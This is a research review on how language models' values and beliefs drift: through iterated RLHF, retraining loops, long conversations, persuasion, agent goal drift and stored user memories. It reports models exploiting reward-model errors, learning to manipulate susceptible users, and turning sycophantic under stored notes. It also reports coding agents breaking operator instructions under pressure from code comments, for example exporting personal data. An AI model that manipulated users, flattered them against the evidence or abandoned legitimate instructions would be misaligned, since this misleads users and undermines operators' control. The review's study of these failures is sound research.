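*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the reference is fixed, each round weighs the evidence against the same prior, but if it moves, the prior already includes the evidence from earlier rounds and training counts that evidence again.

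When the reference model is updated after each round, each new model may look close to its predecessor even when it is far from the original. The penalty in any one round can therefore overstate how tightly training holds the model to the original. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that several rounds with a moving reference have the same ideal solution as one round with the penalty divided by the number of rounds. For example, three rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one round at about 0.17.

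The difference between a fixed and a moving reference is sharper for behaviour that starts out rare. If the original model flattered once in 10,000 replies, training against a fixed reference would raise the rate to about 7 in 10,000. With a moving reference, the rate would reach about 4% after three rounds and 69% after five. A developer who tested only the first update would see almost none of this increase.

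A developer can also mix the two kinds of reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give the exact solution when the penalty puts weight α on the original model and the remaining weight on the current one. Their formula turns out to be the drift rule from the start of this section, if d measures drift by the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, multiplying the odds by 7.4 means adding 2, so

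d(t+1) = (1 − α)·d(t) + 2

The pull k equals α, and the pressure p equals the reward advantage divided by β. The pull is 1 for a fully fixed reference and 0 for a fully moving one. When the fixed and moving references have equal weight, drift settles at 4, with flattery in 74% of replies. When the fixed reference has a weight of 0.2, drift settles at 10, with flattery in 99.9% of replies, so it levels off only after the honest reply has almost disappeared.

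Developers have good reasons to let the reference move, since a fixed one also holds back changes that people want. He and colleagues found that a model trained with the mixed penalty beat the original 88% of the time on a test of helpfulness, compared with 81% for standard training. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Their smallest Pythia model beat the human-written summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% when they periodically reset the reference. Weakening the fixed penalty did not produce the same gain, although the ideal formula suggests that it should. They think the resets help by steering training towards replies that the reward model judges more accurately.

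In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small model through four rounds of training and collected new simulated ratings each time. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable method. When each round started from the previous round's model, the model learned to exploit errors in its reward model and didn't recover in later rounds, even with new ratings.

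These experiments all used a fixed standard of quality, so none of them tests what happens when approval is a poor guide to quality. A moving reference lets training go further in whichever direction the reward favours, which is useful for writing better summaries but dangerous if the reward favours flattery.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score replies to questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, it compared 64 replies that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions but reduced it on the others, so stronger optimisation does not always make a model more sycophantic.

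Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the pressure is greater when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. They have not tested this. Chatbot users usually rate replies to their own prompts, whereas hired raters often judge replies to other people's. If Shapira and colleagues are right, feedback collected after release has a larger p than feedback used before release.

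### Retraining on the answers people keep

Users can shape a model without a reward model or formal ratings, because the answers they choose to share can end up in the next version's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining on answers selected this way maximises the expected reward, as if the developer had optimised for people's preferences directly. It also shows that the process can remain stable if each round includes some real data, which limits drift much as a fixed reference model does.

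The selection usually involves the developer as well as the public. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model a loop in which an owner filters a model's outputs before training, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to keep. If both have the same favourite outputs, all others disappear at an exponential rate. If they share only some favourites, the shared ones survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices matter only among those.

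They also prove that whenever the two sides have different favourites, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result regardless of the starting model. A company that wanted to keep minority tastes in its model would have to give up one of the other two properties. The proof assumes that the original data eventually make up a negligible share of the total, so they exert no lasting pull on the model.

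Keeping some original data may not protect a model when some of the people choosing its outputs try to misdirect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to defend against such people in experiments with image generators. In the drift rule, a positive k guarantees a limit when g is zero, but strong enough pressure can put that limit anywhere.

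Falahati and colleagues also assume that people's preferences never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets the preferences and the model change together. This alters the equilibria, and the paper warns of drifting preferences and a loss of diversity. It proposes steering the outcome by choosing the content of the reference data and its share of each training round, and tests this method on image generators and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

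Changing preferences can undermine even a fixed reference model. In the flattery example, a fixed reference held the rate at 28% because the reward advantage stayed at 1. Suppose instead that users grow used to flattery, and each unit of drift adds half a unit to the next round's pressure. Then k is 1, g is 0.5 and drift settles at 4, which corresponds to 74% flattery. If each unit of drift added more than one unit of pressure, the flattery rate would approach 100% even with the reference fixed.

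### Which wishes should count when wishes change?

Giving users what they want is no longer a clear goal once an AI system can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process by adding a variable for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state as well as the outside world. Whether an action is good can therefore depend on whether it is evaluated with the person's current reward function or a later one.

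In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. The total is therefore −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, and plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

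Using Bob's original wishes would prevent this if the system began interacting with him before his conversion. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one. If he later changed his mind by chance, the system would push him back toward conspiracy theories. Collecting new ratings might not help either, since a converted Bob would keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

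Following a person's original wishes can also lead to an outcome they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would be miserable as one. A system that follows his original wishes encourages him to write poetry and keeps doing so after he has come to dislike it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which wishes a system should satisfy, and find a weakness in each.

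| Wishes that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's final wishes | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| The person's original wishes | The system can lock them in, or pursue them after the person has come to regret them |
| The wishes the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person improve on those wishes, and may still influence them badly |
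| The person's wishes at each moment, with the system barred from changing how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's immediate wishes, with no planning ahead | Some manipulation pays off at once, and the system becomes less capable |
| One set of wishes that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
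| All the wishes the person could come to have, with the system acting only if none of them would favour inaction | Inaction may be the only choice that qualifies |

They think ordinary training on human ratings comes closest to using final wishes, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. A reply can therefore earn a good rating by persuading or flattering the rater. In experiments, models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate the most susceptible users.

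Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial remedy. It would protect Bob, because converting him becomes worthwhile only after three steps. But clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead would choose it, while one that plans further ahead might not. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will change a person if doing so allows a higher average reward in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

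In these deliberately small examples, the designers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. Real developers know much less, but better information about users would not remove the difficulty, which makes it harder to dismiss. More mathematics would not remove it either, because the conspiracy example can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems good for Bob. The designers would still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

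The last answer in the table requires little of that judgement because it allows only changes that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action passes this test, developers should consider whether to build the system.

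## Experiments with fixed weights: long conversations

To measure how a long conversation changes an assistant with fixed weights, researchers need to know what it would have answered before the conversation began.

### Where a model's values start

In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning set most of a model's values, which matched those in the example answers. The researchers classified 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. They add that Engels, Conmy and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

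When the researchers then trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers with opposing values, the effect depended on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, changed the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by at most 0.02, probably because it penalizes moving away from the reference model. DPO moved the model far toward the preferred answers when they matched its existing leaning, but only part of the way when they opposed it. Two developers who collect identical ratings could therefore release assistants with different values if they train with different algorithms.

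The finished model is fairly consistent when its context is empty. In Huang and colleagues' tests, rewording the questions barely changed the scenario choices. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, describe post-training as producing a stable, prosocial assistant persona. However, *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, concludes that post-training steers a model towards a particular persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

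### How a model departs from its usual character

"Persona drift" is a model's gradual departure from the character its developer specified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant persona drift within eight rounds of Llama 2 70B talking to itself.

Lu and colleagues looked for this drift in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They identified a direction in the activations that corresponds to the default assistant. Models moved away from it most in conversations about their own inner workings and in those with emotionally vulnerable users. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along that direction made behaviour steadier.

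Some of this movement may not be gradual. The trade site PPC Land reports that the content of a user's message strongly predicted how assistant-like the reply would be (correlations between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted the change from the model's previous position. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to the latest message, so their usual assistant behavior may return when the user goes back to an ordinary subject.

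Long working sessions give different results. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions with AI agents, most of them for coding, from 29 volunteers. The longest ran to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points in a session, the researchers copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

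A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences might answer "Python" after hours of debugging. Another model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after filler. The difference often appeared by the earliest point the researchers measured and did not keep growing.

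Length alone can't explain this result, because the filler was equally long. The user's approval is not a good explanation either. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the model did not need to have had that exchange with that user. The measure is also closer to manners than to values, because an assistant that admits to liking Python has not necessarily become more willing to help with an attack.

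*Model vs. User* (2026) tracked values more directly. Even when the researchers did not steer the assistant, it expressed its favoured value strongly in its first reply and more mildly in later ones, in line with the user's pull. In another test, both the researchers' steering and the user pushed the model towards valuing power. Under one of four steering methods, the model moved that way for three or four turns, but by the seventh it had returned to its original leaning towards universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature).

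### Debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again.

The task took one of four forms. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change another's position over ten rounds, using one of five techniques: facts, social norms, appeals to values, empathy, or endorsements from high-status people. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words of political writing. In the research task, the model searched the web for material on its own.

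The debates and persuasion used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety issues. The reading and research tasks used 51 political survey questions, on subjects such as gun control, and writings connected with 14 political and historical topics, half of them conservative and half progressive.

The researchers measured stated beliefs by making the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by giving it a task in which each action implied a position, often through a choice of tool. For example, a task might test whether a model that says it supports veganism chooses a vegan restaurant. GPT-5-mini judged which side each action favoured.

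The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated answer or the action changed.

| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
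| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

Persuasion with facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's answers and 27.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The other four techniques changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of GPT-5's answers. After debate, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29 points away from their original side on a scale from 0 to 100, which means many of the changes were much larger than small shifts across the midpoint.

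Web research had less effect on stated answers than reading did, changing at most 10.8% of them. Geng and colleagues think this is partly because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task put long documents directly into the context.

Stated answers changed early in persuasion and then levelled off, much like the equilibria that Dongre and colleagues reported, but actions kept changing as the rounds continued towards ten. A developer who tested only stated opinions could conclude that a model had settled while its behaviour was still changing. Such a test would also have understated the total change in Claude Sonnet 4, since debate altered 40.0% of its actions but only 24.9% of its answers.

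These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary chats. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so many were likely borderline. They also used models as the persuaders and instructed them to keep arguing for ten rounds, which few users would do. Finally, they compared each model's final answers with its first answers, rather than with those of a copy that had spent ten rounds discussing something else, so some of the smaller changes could be ordinary variation.

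Some of GPT-5's large change may have been towards greater caution, and so not for the worse. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request was harmful.

Reading generally moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text, even though nobody argued with them. More reading usually produced more change when the texts were conservative, while change from progressive texts tended to come early or not at all. The models mostly leaned progressive to begin with, which left more room to move in a conservative direction.

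Geng and colleagues then tested whether particular arguments caused the changes in answers. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. On a smaller set of questions and conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both with the full text and with 200 sentences blanked out. The researchers infer that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But a long political book can make the same argument in many places, and a search for similar sentences could miss some of them.

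Models' values seem to change much less when nobody is trying to persuade them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned value profiles to model-generated characters in simulated societies and let them talk. By the paper's stricter measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of the small model Gemma-4-E4B's changed their value position. This measure compares each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it probably misses some late changes.

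### Telling drift from justified revision

We want an assistant to change its answer when someone gives it good evidence that it is wrong. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish this from drift by comparing how often beliefs change when there is new evidence with how often they change when there isn't.

Their dataset contains 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Each series has 10 to 50 sessions. Human annotators scored the user's views after every session, on scales from −1 to 1. In some sessions the user encounters new evidence, in some they contradict an earlier statement, and in others they face pressure towards a different view without any evidence for it.

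The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of evidence sessions in which a model changes its estimate of the user's views by more than 0.15, minus the share of no-evidence sessions in which it does so. A model that changed its estimate by that much in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of no-evidence sessions would score +0.5. With access to relevant earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B +0.19.

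The models had to track a user's beliefs, so these scores do not directly measure the stability of the models' own values. The models also read conversations that people or a different model had already written, so they could not influence the user. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless interpret poor scores as a sign that models nudge people away from their own views.

They also report a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting drift, although across all seven models, a higher score on one usually went with a higher score on the other. GPT-4o is the main exception, with 0.83 for following changes of mind and 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

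The drift measure has a more serious problem. It scores sessions where the user's views should not have changed by comparing the direction of the model's update with the direction of the user's true change. When the true change is zero, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model predicts.

Geng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how facts and social pressure affect models' own beliefs. If GPT-5 had been weighing evidence, facts should have changed its answers much more often than endorsements from high-status people did. Facts changed 72.7% of its answers and endorsements changed 64.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%, and for DeepSeek V3.1 endorsements changed slightly more answers than facts did. Much of the change therefore looks like a response to pressure, although an expert's endorsement can also be evidence.

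*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) applies a similar distinction to what a system records about a user. It proposes that a model check whether a remark is clear and well supported before treating it as a lasting change in the user's preferences.

### Goal drift in agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, often for many steps without human input. Its operator usually states its goal in a system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents with a goal such as maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions managed a simulated investment fund.

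This experiment comes closer to social feedback than a debate does, although it tested a goal given in a prompt rather than a value from training. The agent received emails from dissatisfied staff and investors, along with news of competitors' success. After it began buying stocks that conflicted with its goal, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. The experiment mixed this praise with the other kinds of pressure, so it can't show how much the praise contributed.

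Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with and without the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit drifted towards low emissions by 0.51 to 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions drifted towards profit by 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt, with an instruction to ignore every other objective, greatly reduced the drift. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance with the claim that a change of strategy would help pension funds.

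In a harder test, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its original one. Most agents had more trouble returning the longer the temporary phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, drifting only slightly after more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Agents were also more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new unsuitable ones.

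To test whether length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random text, and drift rose with the number of such turns. The agents seem to have been partly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, an agent's record of its own actions is a source of self-reinforcement, the quantity g in the drift rule.

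Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the investment test with a clear instruction to maximise profit. GPT-4o mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Percentages from models released in 2024 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much a late-2026 model would drift.

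The direction of the pressure can matter as much as its strength. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction told the agent to pass on personal data without anonymising it, because complete records were more useful. In some runs, the code contained comments urging the agent to do the opposite, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a warning of large fines. The researchers also swapped the values favoured by the instruction and the comments, to see which value the agents abandoned more easily.

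GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to pass on raw data when the comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never broke the opposite instruction when the comments appealed to usefulness. In another test, agents had an instruction to skip a security check to save time. Under pressure from the comments, GPT-5 mini broke this instruction more often with each request, and by the ninth request it did so in every run.

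In these cases the agents drifted from their instructions towards values that they probably acquired in training. GPT-5 mini did not follow the operator's instruction consistently, but its preference for security held up well. Such a drift could also explain why Arike and colleagues' agents moved more readily from profit to low emissions than from low emissions to profit, though differences between the messages might have been responsible.

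Stable values of this kind can still be a weakness, because someone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey a legitimate instruction. Not every model favoured the safer value. Comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to export personal data against its instructions. All the tests involved privacy or security, so it is unclear whether agents would defend other values the same way.

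### Longer relationships with companions

Companion chatbots may face more emotional pressure than coding agents, since some users come to them for affection and return for weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed GPT-4.1's replies in vulnerable conversations over four weeks and found that the model's rate of probing replies fell by 6.2 percentage points.

The fall was almost identical when the researchers recalculated the figures as if the mix of users' emotional states had stayed the same as in the first week. This makes a change in users' needs a less likely cause, though people may have disclosed more within each state as time went on.

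Simulated users give researchers more control. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a model plays a user who tries to form a one-sided emotional bond with an assistant. The study combines four kinds of user with five patterns of escalation and runs each combination five times on each of eight frontier models, 800 conversations in total. Because every model is tested on the same patterns, researchers can compare how models respond to growing attachment without waiting for real people to become attached. *Best Friends, Not Forever*, by Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, which *RealCompanion* (2026) cites, evaluates persona collapse and behavioural drift in AI companions over long periods.

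### What a new session restores

A new chat without stored memories returns the model to its starting point, but it can be as persuadable as before, so the same arguments may move it again.

Coding tools regularly compact long sessions, replacing earlier material with a shorter version to make room. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not reliably restore the usual assistant manner. A short scripted exchange, which reminded the model that it was an assistant and demonstrated the expected style of answer, did so in nearly all the models they tested. Control versions of the exchange suggest that the interruption itself may have caused part of the improvement.

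A new model can also inherit drift if it receives an old transcript. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps in the investment simulation and then had other models take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Many others bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones. The effect varied with the task, and early results from a simulated emergency room showed a different pattern.

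Correcting the instructions partway through a session may not be enough either. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. They may not have detected the change, or they may have given more weight to their own past actions. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. With some models, an operator who discovers drift may have to discard the transcript as well as correct the prompt.

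## Experiments with stored memories of a user: sycophancy

If an assistant keeps notes on a user, a new chat doesn't start with a clean context. Suppose a user says in March that antibiotics clear up their colds. The assistant explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses, and the user changes the subject. In May the user has a cold and asks what to take. The assistant's answer may depend on what the memory system stored from the March conversation.

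### From a remark to an answer

A language model first reads the conversation and writes short notes about the user to store, such as "takes antibiotics for colds". In an audit of real ChatGPT memories, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95.4% of 7,051 updates happened automatically rather than at a user's command, although OpenAI's help page stressed what users choose to teach the system. Some notes go beyond facts. For example, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions, from which a model could infer what kind of answer would comfort that user. The model that writes the notes can also save the remark about antibiotics but leave out the explanation that followed it.

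The system then stores the note, and later notes may contradict it. If the user gives up antibiotics in April, the system may keep both the old statement and the new one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on preferences that had changed. A memory system called A-Mem nearly always supplied the old preference together with the new one, and the small model Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24% of the time.

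When the user returns, the system retrieves notes that seem relevant to the question, usually by comparing meanings. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many commercial assistants skip this step and put all the notes into the system prompt. Systems that do retrieve notes tend to return too many. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, and the memory systems still supplied notes. More precise retrieval would not help with the question about the cold, because a note about antibiotics matches that question closely.

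Finally, software adds the notes to the context, often with an instruction about how to use them, and the model answers. Hu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it computes the next word. Per word, the notes received more than twice as much attention as the question. This fits the other results, but it does not prove that a note changed the answer.

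A stored note can also improve an answer, as when an assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian and leaves out chicken recipes. The note becomes a problem when a question calls for evidence or independent judgement and the model follows the user's old opinion instead.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students sent the study's chatbot the questions they would normally have asked another assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. Each student sent about 90 queries, on subjects from personal finance to the health of dairy calves.

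The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them. Each ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

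Each model answered in four conditions: with no other context, with unrelated machine-generated chats matching a student's conversation in length, with the student's real conversation, and with a memory profile. A model wrote the profile from that conversation, summarizing the student's personality in at most 20 sentences. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points in each other condition. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

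| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |

The largest change, which Jain and colleagues write as "+45%", is a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30% to roughly 75%, because the figure is a coefficient from a regression on an outcome coded 0 or 1. A reader could mistake it for a relative increase of 45%, which would be a rise from 30% to only about 44%. Strictly, the estimates in the last two columns are for students who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference.

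GPT-5.1 was the least affected, but a second analysis that combined all the kinds of context still found a small but significant rise of 5.8 points in its sycophancy with memory profiles.

The synthetic chats contained nothing about the students, yet they made three of the models more agreeable. Some of the effect of a real conversation may therefore come just from the length of the context. Length can't explain the effect of the profiles, which were far shorter than the conversations they summarised. For Claude Sonnet 4, the profile raised sycophancy by 33 points and the full conversation by 2.

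Two possible causes are what the profile left out and the wording of the prompts. The prompt that produced the profiles asked for the user's key personality traits, and the prompt that delivered them told the model to use those traits in its response. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information in the profile. They didn't test the same instructions with an empty profile or another student's, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the profile's content. They also couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because companies don't give outside programs access to them.

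### Why political mirroring needed a good guess

Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their politics, without knowing which of two versions had drawn on their conversation.

On average, the conversation made no significant difference. To see whether it mattered for some students, the researchers had each model guess the student's political views. Students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model's explanations matched the student's views more closely when its guess had been very accurate than when it had declined to guess, by about 0.25 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 for Claude.

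This makes sense, because a model can't lean towards views it hasn't detected, and a student who had asked only about statistics software hadn't revealed any. When someone asks for advice, though, a model can often guess the answer they want without any history with them. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" probably hopes to hear "no". In the advice test, accurate guesses about a student's personality made no significant difference to how often the models agreed.

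The political result is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned students to reveal their politics. It also comes from full conversations, so the effect of memory profiles on political explanations is unknown.

### Switching the notes off, or swapping them

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether the contents of the notes were responsible. Their benchmark pairs invented but realistic notes with questions that should be answered objectively, and 200 of these pairs test for sycophancy. They asked each of 18 models every question three times and counted a failure if any of the three replies deferred to the user's stored beliefs. The median failure rate was 97.8%.

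An automated search generated the pairs and favoured those that made models fail, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users get a sycophantic answer. Counting the worst of three replies also raises the rate. When only the first reply is counted, the median failure rate was about 87%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 36% of the time instead of 59%.

With memory switched off, the average failure rate across the five models checked fell to about 30%. Some of the remaining failures are probably ordinary sycophancy, but some may be measurement error. The judge model could see the notes even when the tested model could not, so it may have marked replies as deferential when they only happened to agree with a belief in the notes. A judge without access to the notes would give a cleaner baseline.

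In another control, the researchers took 50 samples from each of two tests and replaced each user's notes with notes from another sample. The rate of sycophancy failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. The models still received notes, so the failures in this test depended mostly on the notes' content rather than their presence.

### What extraction loses

A full transcript of the March conversation would contain the assistant's explanation as well as the user's mistake. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts with extracted notes. They simulated short conversations in which a user voiced a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral norm that would excuse bad behaviour. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They measured the share of questions that a model had answered correctly without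 any context but now answered with the user's wrong option.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's side 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, so doing well on one memory benchmark does not guarantee doing well on another.

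Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to save what the user said and drop what the assistant said. Varying the assistant's behaviour in the original conversation supports this. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep some of what the assistant said, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction came from the user and was therefore saved.

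The wording around the notes also matters. On moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 31.2% with the notes in their usual prompt, 21.4% with the full conversation in that prompt, and 20.0% with the notes presented as if they were chat history. These results support Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions, though they leave a large role for extraction.

Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that better notes would not be enough. Across three memory systems, 61 to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In one task, the model had to follow verified evidence over a user's preference, for example when the user's favourite laptop had worse specifications than another. The memory system A-Mem supplied both the evidence and the preference every time, but Qwen3-8B got only 26% right, while the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 83% with the same system.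 So whether a one-sided note does harm depends partly on the model using it.

### When notes change moral judgements and reasons

Hu and colleagues tested value-level sycophancy, which they define as consistently taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances. They built user profiles from long dialogues and wrote questions with exaggerated value claims that invited agreement. Another model scored the replies from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance).

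| Model | Without memory | With memory, across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.4 | 43.4 to 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 56.2 to 67.0 |
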